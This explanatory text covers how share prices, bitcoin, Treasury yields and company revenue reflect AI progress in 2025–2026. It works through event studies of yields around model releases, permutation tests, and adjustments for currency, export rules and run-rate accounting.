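The rate loading, β₂, is usually much smaller in a regression than the formula implies. The market term already includes the whole market's response to interest rates, so β₂ measures only the share's extra sensitivity. The formula also holds growth constant, but yields often rise because the economy is doing better, which also raises expected profits.

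### Growth news and rate news

Shares and yields together can show which kind of news arrived:

| | Yields fall | Yields rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares rise** | Investors expect lower interest rates from the Fed | Investors expect faster growth |
| **Shares fall** | Investors expect slower growth, or want safer assets | Investors expect higher interest rates from the Fed |

Shares and bond yields both fell on November 5, so fear of higher interest rates can't have been the main cause. A sudden worry about general growth is also unlikely, because the economic news was good. A rise in fear among investors fits better, since the VIX, an index of the volatility they expect in the S&P 500, rose by more than 65 percent. Investors probably moved some of their money from shares into bonds.

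Shares and yields fell again on December 4, and the jobs report looked like bad news about growth, but outside technology it was partly good news about interest rates. AI companies dominate the S&P 500, so the index can fall while other shares rise. *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Korea Times, notes that homebuilders' shares rose because lower yields raised the prospect of cheaper mortgages. Traders went from expecting three further quarter-point rate increases in 2027 to expecting two.

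The timing also links the day's fall in bond yields to the jobs report, since almost all of it came after the release. The ten-year yield was 5.07 percent just before the report and 5.01 percent that afternoon. If lower rates added 0.4 percent to Nvidia's share price that day, as the illustrative loading implies, all other influences, including the general market and AI news, together lowered it by about 8.2 percent, slightly more than the total fall.

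### AI factors in published research

Serfaty and Francis identified their factor from share prices, whereas *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* builds one from the use of AI models through the service OpenRouter. The paper uses weekly growth in tokens (the pieces of text that models process), dollars spent and number of users. It scales the three series to have the same variance and takes their first principal component, which has weights of 0.665 on tokens, 0.559 on spending and 0.496 on users. In a week when token growth was one standard deviation above average, spending growth half a standard deviation above and user growth average, the factor would be 0.665 + 0.559 × 0.5 = 0.94. The factor accounts for 56.5 percent of the three series' joint variance, compared with about 33 percent if they were unrelated.

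Every week, the study regresses each firm's weekly returns from the previous 13 weeks on this factor and the market. Between March 2024 and March 2026, firms in the top fifth by loading on the factor went on to outperform those in the bottom fifth by 0.60 percent a week. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026), an earlier version of the study, reported 0.64 percent.

The result could merely reflect the boom in AI shares over the same period. Adding the return on semiconductor shares to the regression that estimates the loadings reduced the gap to 0.35 percent a week. After a further adjustment for five common factors and momentum (the tendency of shares that have recently outperformed to keep outperforming), the gap was 0.26 percent and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding returns on high-technology shares instead of semiconductor shares left a gap of 0.49 percent.

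Thirteen weeks is also a short period for estimating a loading. The firms at both extremes are unusually volatile, with a standard deviation of about 8 percent in weekly returns. Chance alone could give such a firm a response of roughly 8 ÷ √13 = 2.2 percent to a typical weekly movement in the factor, while the average estimated response in the top fifth is 2.9 percent. Many firms are therefore probably in the wrong group. Random misplacement would tend to hide a real gap in returns rather than create one, and the result stays positive when the study shrinks the noisy loadings towards the average.

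The AI-use factor and the hardware factor measure different things. High-technology firms have an average loading close to zero on AI use, and the chipmaker AMD has one of the most negative loadings in the S&P 500. AMD fell by 17.3 percent on November 5 and by more than 8 percent on December 4. A forecaster using the hardware factor would have read both days as very bad news about AI, but a portfolio built from AI use might have gained from AMD's fall.

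Standard risk models can miss an AI factor altogether. SimCorp used a model based on familiar characteristics such as industry to break down the 2026 returns of a portfolio of AI companies. The model's factors did not explain about 44 percent of the portfolio's gain relative to its benchmark. This unexplained part, the residual, does not measure AI's effect, because it includes every kind of company news and the industry factors may already contain part of the AI boom.

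### Capability news and business news in one factor

A fall in the AI hardware factor could come from cheaper models, as in January 2025, or from limits on construction, disappointing revenue or doubts about a company's accounts. The regression assigns the effects of all these causes to β₃. Of these causes, only cheaper models are AI progress, and they lowered the factor.

News about capability can also move AI-related shares in opposite directions, as it did in the software sell-off of early 2026. The index provider FTSE Russell reports that finance, media and medical services were also among the worst-performing industries in early February. A portfolio containing both the likely disruptors and the companies they threaten would move little even if investors had learned a lot about AI.

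Anthropic's shares rose on December 4, which makes it unlikely that investors had lost faith in AI models altogether. Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing capacity, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, and SoftBank fell too. These movements suggest that investors mainly doubted OpenAI's ability to pay for its plans, and perhaps expected its customers to go to Anthropic. A flat quarter for one company is weak evidence about AI progress, since its rivals may be improving faster.

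Very strong direct evidence of AI capability appeared in the same weeks. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, that he had found with the company's AI. METR's latest update, with its week-long tasks, came out the same day. Nvidia's shares fell that day by more than the 7.8 percent they lost on December 4, according to the Chinese report on the later fall. A forecaster relying on Nvidia's shares would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the technology. The shares could fall despite this progress because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis earns chipmakers nothing directly, and investors may already have expected progress of this kind.

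### Bitcoin and the cryptography warning

In early December, an AI signal appeared outside AI shares, in the price of bitcoin. Bitcoin depends on digital signatures that no one should be able to forge. Anthropic had announced findings about post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Days later, on December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged faster upgrades to encryption, citing recent discoveries by AI laboratories (Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*). Bitcoin fell 13 percent the next day (Inquisitr, 2026, *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning*). By early December 5 it was below $41,000, about half its price on November 4 (Inquisitr, 2026, *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022*).

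The fall came closer in time to the NSA's warning than to Anthropic's announcement. Between the announcement and the warning, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had explained that Anthropic's results did not break Bitcoin. As with R1, AI shares fell when an alarming interpretation reached a wide audience. The discoveries behind the NSA's warning remain undisclosed, and US agencies have said the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

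Other cryptocurrencies provide a comparison group. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026), a Reuters report from December 4, says that bitcoin fell 15 percent in 48 hours. Over 24 hours, Zcash, whose developers are working on protection against quantum computers, rose around 30 percent, and NEAR, which advertises such protection, rose nearly 10 percent. A general sell-off would have pushed all of them down, so fear about encryption is by far the best explanation for the difference.

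The main alternative explanations for bitcoin's sudden fall on December 3 don't fit its timing. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, quotes an analysis that also blames a $6.3 billion hack of the exchange Binance, uncertain US regulation and expectations of higher interest rates. The hack happened in October, and interest rate expectations eased on December 4. These factors may explain part of bitcoin's decline of about 40 percent for the year, but not the sudden fall. A slump in shares can't explain it either, because the S&P 500 was still up for the week at that day's close. Forced selling by traders who had borrowed to buy cryptocurrencies probably made the fall larger.

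Bitcoin's price is still a poor measure of AI progress. Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at Bernstein, describes the price as a bet on whether developers will upgrade the network before quantum computers can attack it. Standard Chartered halved its end-2027 price forecast to $100,000, partly because Bitcoin has no central authority to order an upgrade. If developers agreed on a quick upgrade, the price could recover while AI's ability to find weaknesses in encryption kept growing.

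## Treasury yields around thirty AI model releases

US government bonds, called Treasuries, have a less obvious connection to AI than AI shares and bitcoin do. But a Treasury's yield, the yearly return to someone who holds it until the government repays, depends on what investors expect of the whole economy. Yields should therefore move if investors come to believe that AI will transform living standards. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines yields around thirty AI model releases. In the July 2026 version, long-term yields fell around the releases, although standard theory implies that they should have risen.

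### Why economists expected yields to rise

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect humanity to die out have none. Either belief makes savings scarcer and raises interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, applied this reasoning to AI using a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

**real interest rate = ρ + growth ÷ σ**

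The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. Rho (ρ) measures impatience and includes the risk of dying, and sigma (σ) measures how readily people move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and 30 percent growth gives 31 percent. At the end of 2022, the real rate on thirty-year Treasuries was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either did not expect AI to raise growth that much within thirty years or were badly wrong.

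Uncertainty works in the other direction, because people save more when the future is harder to predict. In a later draft, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the same three economists add a term for it:

**real interest rate = ρ + growth ÷ σ − variance of growth ÷ (2σ²)**

With σ at 1, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in growth lowers the rate by 0.5 points (0.10² ÷ 2). AI news that raised expected growth by 0.5 points and added that much uncertainty would leave the rate unchanged.

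The data only loosely support the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues compared real rates with professional forecasts of growth in up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by 1 percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about half a point. Changes in the forecasts explained at most a tenth of the variation in rates. Chow and colleagues still preferred bonds to shares as a gauge of AI expectations, because faster growth raises both profits and interest rates and so could either raise or lower share prices.

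### Averaging over many releases

Andrews and Farboodi collected major updates to the main models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. These four laboratories appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' choices between pairs of answers. Of the 30 release dates, one falls in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi tracked yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after it, then repeated the analysis with 30 days on either side.

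A window that long would be useless for studying a single release, because yields also respond to inflation figures, central bank decisions and other news. Suppose the ten-year yield typically moves by 6 basis points a day (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points). Over the 31 days of the shorter window, unrelated news would then move it up or down by about 6 × √31 = 33 basis points, which would hide a 12-point fall caused by a release. But unrelated news pushes yields up around some releases and down around others, so its effects partly cancel in an average. Across 30 separate windows, the error in the average shrinks to about 33 ÷ √30 = 6 basis points, and an average fall of 12 would be about twice the error.

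Averaging yield changes across the thirty releases removes the effect of other news only if that news arrives at random relative to the releases. If laboratories tended to release models just before some other event that lowers yields, the average would still include that event's effect.

The windows are also far from separate. Thirty windows of 61 days add up to 1,830 days, in a period with only about 820 trading days. In 2025 a typical day fell inside about four of the longer windows at once. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, had introduced when extending an earlier version of their work:

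**change in yield on a day = sum of α(j) over all releases whose window includes that day + error**

Here j is the number of trading days since a release, and is negative before it. Each α(j) is the average effect on day j. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and xAI released Grok 1.5 two days later. May 16 was three trading days after GPT-4o's release and one after Grok 1.5's, so the regression models that day's change in yield as α(3) + α(1) + error. Adding the α values from the start of the window to any later day gives the total change up to that day.

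This correction separates overlapping releases only if each one has the same effect and the effects add up. If GPT-5 had a larger effect than Grok 4.1, the estimates for different days would mix their effects. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this but consider an imperfect correction better than ignoring the overlap.

### Random release dates

Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to find out how often chance alone would produce such a fall. The test is a placebo test like the one with pencils, repeated many times with random dates.

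1. Fit the regression to the real release dates and record the total change in yield at the end of the window.
2. Pick random trading days as false release dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones: one in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025.
3. Fit the regression again with the false dates and record the total change.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there are 5,000 false results.
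5. Count how many false results are lower than the real one and how many are higher. Take the smaller count, add 1, divide by 5,001 and double the answer.

The p-value is the probability of a change at least as extreme as the observed one, in either direction, if the releases had no effect. For example, if 97 of the false sets produced a larger fall than the real set, the p-value would be 2 × (97 + 1) ÷ 5,001 = 0.039.

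The random dates need to match the number of releases in each year because more than half of the releases came in 2025, when long-term yields were generally drifting down. Random dates in 2025 reflect the same drift, so the releases stand out only if yields fell more around them.

### Shifted yields

When one laboratory releases a model, its rivals may hurry theirs out, creating clusters of releases that randomly chosen dates would rarely reproduce. The time-shift test keeps the real pattern of releases and shifts the yields in time instead.

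1. Fit the regression to the real data.
2. Slide the whole series of yields one day later, so that each release lines up with the wrong day, and fit the regression again.
3. Do the same for every shift from 1 to 199 trading days, in both directions, which gives 398 false results.
4. Take the smaller of the two counts as before, add 1, divide by 200 and double the answer.

The test divides by 200 even though there are 398 false results, which makes the p-value roughly twice as large as a simple count would. This penalty is necessary because the false results are not independent, since a series shifted by 50 days looks almost the same as one shifted by 51. If 7 of the false results showed a larger fall than the real data, the p-value would be 2 × 8 ÷ 200 = 0.08.

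This test requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop the eight releases after July 7, 2025, leaving 22. It also assumes that yields behave the same way throughout the period, which is doubtful because the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates in early 2023 and began cutting them in September 2024.

### What happened to yields

On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. The fall was clearest for bonds with maturities of five years or longer. Yields also fell on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with prices, so their yields are real interest rates.

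Among seven Treasury maturities and five TIPS maturities, at least one could easily look significant by chance. Andrews and Farboodi corrected for this by comparing the largest change among the real series with the largest change among all twelve in each false result. The first two rows of this table show the corrected p-values for all thirty releases. The other rows divide the releases by whether forecasts of general AI moved earlier or later.

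| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only one of the four p-values is below 0.05, and only with the shorter window. Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling each test's smaller p-value gives a single p-value for both windows, which is 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that yields fell.

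The first version of the study, from July 2025, used 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024 and also found that yields fell by more than 10 basis points, according to MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*. It is somewhat reassuring that the result held in the longer sample. When Andrews and Farboodi analysed 2025 separately, yields again fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, although the estimate was imprecise. Testing only the seven releases that followed the first version would be cleaner still, because nobody could have chosen the method to fit them.

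### Using forecasts to sort the news

A new model can disappoint as well as impress, so Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts future events, to tell which happened. More than 1,900 people had forecast when someone would announce the first general AI system, defined as a single system that could pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on a set of knowledge tests. Andrews and Farboodi measured how the median forecast changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13.

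Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward, as the table shows. However, a significant fall in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ. The other 13 releases may have been too few to reveal a smaller fall.

A rank correlation checks whether releases with larger changes in the forecast also had larger changes in yields. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. Over the shorter window it was 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, so the more a release brought the forecast forward, the more yields tended to fall. Over the longer window the correlations dropped to 0.15 and 0.22, and the corrected p-value rose from 0.003 to 0.441.

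The 0.003 figure probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats all thirty releases as separate cases. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on January 30, 2025, and OpenAI released o3-mini the next day. Their windows overlap except for one day at each end, so yields and forecasts change by almost the same amount in both. If releases within a trading week of each other are counted as one, about 23 separate cases remain.

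### Checks for other causes

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on March 10, 2023, and yields fell sharply as frightened investors bought Treasuries. Four days later, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude 1. Andrews and Farboodi re-estimated the effect of releases on yields without that date, and then without each possible set of one, two or three dates. Leaving out any one date changed the results little. When they left out two or three, yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant.

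Three series were also added to the regression to control for other news: an index of how far economic figures differed from forecasts, the VIX volatility index, and an index of the mood of economic news articles. Each entered with its values from the previous 15 days. The fall in yields remained significant for longer maturities. These controls only partly represent other news, and if the VIX itself responds to AI releases, controlling for it could remove part of the effect.

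Laboratories might also time their releases around events that move bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the permutation test with false dates taken from six calendars instead of all trading days. The calendars covered Federal Reserve meetings, big technology conferences, inflation reports, jobs reports, retail sales reports and auctions of long-term Treasuries. At long maturities, the fall in yields around the releases that brought forecasts forward was still unusually large compared with changes around the dates in each calendar. This makes it unlikely that any of these events explains the result.

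### Little response in shares

The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares behaved much the same around the releases as around random dates, except for short periods early in the window. This seems strange if bond investors thought the releases were important.

The test may be too weak to detect a response in share prices. If Nvidia's shares move by 3 percent on a typical day, unrelated news moves them by about 3 × √61 = 23 percent over the 61-day window. Averaging over 30 windows reduces this to about 4 percent, so Andrews and Farboodi could easily have missed a rise of 5 percent, even before allowing for overlap between windows. For the S&P 500, with daily moves of 1 percent, the same calculation gives an error of about 1.4 percent. Shareholders may also have expected many of the releases, as they did GPT-4.

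### What could make yields fall

Under the Ramsey rule, falling yields mean that investors expected slower consumption growth or thought extinction and limitless abundance less likely. Abundance has the same effect on bonds as extinction because extra money would be worth nothing. Andrews and Farboodi estimated the change in expectations from real interest rates more than ten years ahead, which fell by 0.098 percentage points per release compared with other dates. They assumed that a 1-point fall in expected growth lowers the real rate by 2 points, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5. If only growth expectations changed, expected annual growth would have fallen by 0.098 ÷ 2 = 0.049 points per release, or 1.47 points over all thirty. If only the yearly probability of extinction or abundance changed, it would have fallen by 0.098 points per release, or 2.93 points in total.

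These totals are hard to believe. American consumption per person normally grows by around 2 percent a year, so the totals would mean that investors gave up on most future growth during a boom in AI shares. Andrews and Farboodi treat the size of the totals as a reason to look for other explanations.

A change in perceived extinction risk cannot by itself explain the price changes. If humanity died out, ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries would both become worthless, so a change in that risk alone would move both prices by the same proportion. But long-term ordinary Treasuries gained more than inflation-protected ones, so investors must have changed their minds about something else too, probably long-term inflation.

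Other economists have proposed explanations in which investors expect AI to speed up growth and yields still fall.

- **Uneven gains.** Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The owners of risky assets collect the gains, and the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less. Chow and colleagues had argued against such reasoning in 2023, because asset prices depend mostly on the wealthy, who would still want to spend their coming riches early. Maresca's own earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), gave the opposite result, with people's beliefs about AI pushing interest rates up well before any breakthrough.
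- **More saving by the rich.** Wealthy households save a larger share of their gains. Ricardo Caballero of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that an AI boom enriches them, and that their extra saving lowers interest rates.
- **Fear of losing work.** The bond investment firm PIMCO suggests that households worried about their jobs save more and buy safe assets.
- **Better public finances.** Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes Treasuries safer.

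Kung, Lustig and Paron quantify the last explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026). According to the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, federal revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Conversely, Kung et al. estimate that 0.1 points of extra growth would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent, to the value of federal debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points. In their data, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15 days around 17 releases. Proportionally, investors would have had to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.013 points per release to explain that fall. This is far more plausible than a 0.049-point fall in the forecast, but the explanation depends on Congress not spending the extra revenue or cutting taxes.

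The other markets that Andrews and Farboodi studied offer weak tests of these explanations. If Treasuries had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but its price showed no clear pattern around the releases. If AI gains had enriched shareholders and made them save more, shares should have risen, although noise in the data could hide a moderate rise. If investors had rushed into the safest assets, Treasury yields should have fallen further than yields on company bonds, but around the 17 releases, yields on high-quality company bonds fell by at least as much.

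Fear of losing work is harder to test. Andrews and Farboodi found that uncertainty about total consumption explained very little of the fall in yields. But total consumption can be predictable while individual workers become much less sure of their incomes. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that labour market disruption would fit the results, but that the study had no specific evidence for it.

### The opposite result for open-weight models

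The four laboratories in the main sample keep their best models on their own computers. Other developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and modify them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) analysed 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight. Thirty-year yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. For all 47 releases combined, the effect was close to zero.

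The two kinds of model use much the same technology, and forecasts of general AI moved similarly around both. If yields responded to AI progress itself, they should have moved in the same direction around both kinds of release. Björkegren suggests several reasons why they might not. Open models could lead many firms to borrow for their own AI projects, which would push interest rates up, or investors could expect the benefits of open models to reach more people.

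The evidence for a fall in yields around closed releases is stronger than for a rise around open ones. Björkegren's regression measures yields relative to their average trend, but the 47 windows cover most of the calendar about twice, leaving few ordinary days for comparison. A below-average movement around closed releases therefore tends to appear as an above-average movement around open ones. A simpler calculation without the trend also shows yields falling by about 10 basis points around closed releases and rising by about 10 around open ones, but most of that rise is within the range that random dates produce.

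Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward and those that pushed it back. This casts doubt on Andrews and Farboodi's most significant result, although the samples differ. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell mainly around the releases that brought the forecast forward, but the result was less significant.

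### Falls that began before the releases

Yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this to leaks, since some outsiders use new models early. METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But early access for a few testers doesn't show that bond traders changed their views of the economy. A separate cause that tended to occur shortly before releases would produce the same pattern.

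If leaks were the cause, yields should fall earlier when many people had advance access and later when a release came as a surprise. Prediction markets could help date the leaks. Björkegren notes that bets on the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5 began to shift four days before the release, although rumours about its quality had circulated for months.

The difference between the two groups of releases is just as hard to explain. If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields stayed roughly the same when forecasts moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, the average probability rose by 0.5 points around the 13 releases that delayed the first forecast and by 1.3 points around the other 17. Almost all of this rise came in 2022 and 2023, because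 the probability was above 95 percent by the autumn of 2023 and could hardly go higher, so the explanation is untested for most of the releases.

### Yields as an indicator of AI progress

Even if releases do lower yields, other forces have outweighed them. PIMCO tracked the real interest rate that investors expect for the period from five to ten years ahead. On 43 release days since January 2023, the rate fell by about 100 basis points in total. It rose by about 100 over the whole period, so it rose by about 200 on all other days combined. In a separate analysis, PIMCO (2026) reports that the ten-year yield rose by 51 basis points between February 27, 2026, just before a conflict began, and late May, which is about five times the typical fall around a release.

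AI may have caused some of the rise. Investors who buy the bonds that pay for data centres have less money left for Treasuries. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect this borrowing to be large and persistent. When thirty-year yields rose in May to their highest level since 2007, analysts blamed AI borrowing, inflation and expectations about the Federal Reserve, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) is more sceptical, because AI companies now pay higher interest relative to the government, which makes their bonds a poorer substitute for Treasuries.

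AI could therefore raise or lower yields in a given month, depending on whether borrowing for data centres or news about models has the larger effect. A forecaster could not separate the two effects using only the level of yields, and would also need to know whether the latest model was open or closed.

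## Revenue at chipmakers and AI companies

Revenue is better evidence of AI use than bond yields are, because it reflects what customers have already paid for AI rather than what investors expect of it. But prices, exchange rates, export rules and accounting choices also affect revenue, so an analyst has to remove their effects before treating a sales figure as evidence about AI.

### Volume, price and currency

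For small changes, revenue growth splits into three parts:

**revenue growth ≈ volume growth + price growth + currency effect**

Suppose a Taiwanese chipmaker sells 100 chips at US$10 each when a US dollar is worth 32 Taiwan dollars. The next quarter it sells 130 chips at US$11, and the US dollar is worth 30. Its revenue rises from NT$32,000 to NT$42,900, or 34.1 percent. Adding the contributions of volume (30 points), price (10) and currency (−6.25) gives 33.75 percent, slightly less than the actual rise because the three changes compound. Multiplying the growth factors gives the exact answer (1.30 × 1.10 × 0.9375 = 1.341), and adding is unreliable when the changes are large.

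How revenue growth splits between volume and price depends on the unit used to measure volume. Suppose a new chip costs 50 percent more than the old one and does three times as much computing. If customers buy as many chips as before, volume measured in chips is flat and the price rises by 50 percent. Measured in computing, volume triples and the price halves. Revenue grows by 50 percent either way, but only the second split captures the technical improvement.

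TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, publishes its revenue every month in Taiwan dollars, although it bills most customers in US dollars. In the second quarter of 2025 the two currencies gave quite different pictures:

| TSMC, 2025 | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, NT$ billion | 839.3 | 933.8 | +11.3% |
| Revenue, US$ billion | 25.5 | 30.1 | +17.8% |
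| Taiwan dollars per US dollar | 32.9 | 31.1 | −5.5% |

The Taiwan dollar jumped in May 2025 amid speculation that Taiwan would let it rise to please Washington in trade talks. As a result, TSMC's monthly revenue figures, which are in Taiwan dollars, understated its growth in US dollars by over a third. Dividing each month's revenue by that month's average exchange rate corrects most of this. A three-month total is safer than a single month because monthly revenue is noisy. TSMC's revenue fell by 17.7 percent in June 2025, during a record quarter. Phones, cars and other products also made up about 40 percent of TSMC's revenue.

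Price matters more for memory chips. Soto and colleagues use the Bank of Korea's export price indexes for DRAM and for all semiconductors as a proxy for the cost of running AI. The same indexes can help convert the value of Korean chip exports into volumes, but the prices have to match the products. In January 2026 Korea's chip exports were worth about twice as much as a year earlier, while the contract price of one common memory chip, the 8-gigabit DDR4, had risen about eightfold. Dividing the increase in value by the increase in price wrongly implies that volume fell by three-quarters, because much of the export value comes from high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, whose price followed a different path.

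AI probably caused much of that price increase, because manufacturers moved production to AI memory and left ordinary memory scarce. The extra revenue therefore belongs to the AI component, but it is a poor sign of AI progress because higher memory prices make models more expensive to run.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower version of its AI chips, to comply with US limits on exports to China. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 there. In its filings for the quarter to April 27, Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the rule, another $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

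The charge reduced profit but not revenue. Nvidia's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 61.0 percent and would have been 71.3 percent without the charge. The lost sales did reduce revenue, and there are two ways to remove their effect.

| $ billion | Feb–Apr 2025 | May–Jul 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | 44.1 | 46.7 | 6% |
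| Billed to China and Hong Kong | 5.5 | 2.8 | −50% |
| Billed everywhere else | 38.5 | 44.0 | 14% |
| Reported revenue plus estimated lost H20 sales | 46.6 | 54.7 | 17% |

Nvidia's sales excluding China grew by 14 percent, although its reported growth of 6 percent looks like a slowdown in demand for AI chips. Adding back the lost sales gives 17 percent, but that relies on Nvidia's own estimate and assumes that it could not have sold the chips elsewhere. It sold about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China in the second of these quarters. Growth excluding China is the better measure because it uses recorded sales.

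The series still misses some demand from China, partly because these figures go by the customer's billing address. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18 percent of its revenue to Singapore but shipped less than 2 percent there. Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and those chips count as sales to the data centre owner's country. The series also leaves out the AI chips that Huawei sells within China, so it would show no growth if Chinese companies replaced Nvidia's chips with domestic ones.

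Smuggled chips also count as sales outside China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At an illustrative $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $3.5 billion, or about 3 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year. Smuggling on this scale would barely change the growth rate. But a sudden crackdown could cut sales in the countries the chips pass through, which an analyst might mistake for weak demand there.

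In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Sales to China in late 2026 are harder to establish because in early December 2026 Nvidia delayed the quarterly report that would normally break down revenue by location. According to 每日经济新闻, the company said that senior managers had failed to disclose relationships as its conflict-of-interest policy requires. Any figure for China in that quarter is provisional until the report appears.

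### Annualised revenue

AI laboratories usually publicise annualised revenue, also called the run rate, which projects recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic's formula, as Ehsan explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (2026), has two parts:

**run rate = 13 × usage fees from the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees**

Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion for October 31, 2026. With an invented split, customers paying $5 billion for usage in 28 days and $1.33 billion in monthly subscriptions would produce that total, with $65 billion from usage and $16 billion from subscriptions.

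An extra $100 million of usage in those four weeks adds $1.3 billion to the figure, even if it came from one customer's unusual project. Holidays can lower the figure. Anthropic's filing says the figure can include payments from customers whom the company later finds to have broken its usage policies, and that nobody outside the company has verified the figure.

Accounting revenue can be used to check reported run rates. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.956 billion, or about $67.8 billion at an annual rate. This should roughly match the run rate in the middle of the quarter, which was $65 billion according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026), published on August 18. The two figures differ by about 4 percent, so Anthropic's run rate seems to be a fair guide to its sales.

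OpenAI is a private company and publishes no comparable accounts. It declined to tell Forlini (2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*) how it calculates its run rate. OpenAI and Anthropic also record sales through cloud providers differently (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. In September 2026, news outlets reported OpenAI's run rate as $70 billion, which was based on Anthropic's method, but it was $50 billion by OpenAI's own method.

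### OpenAI's flat autumn

While OpenAI's run rate stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, Anthropic's rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in October alone. Putting both companies on the same basis changes the comparison considerably:

| Run rate, $ billion | End of September 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 71 | 81 (October 31) |
| OpenAI, by its own method | 50 | 50 (November 30) |
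| OpenAI, by Anthropic's method | 70 | about 70 |

The last figure assumes that OpenAI's partner sales also stayed flat. If so, the two companies were level in September, and Anthropic was about $11 billion ahead in the latest figures, compared with an apparent gap of $31 billion.

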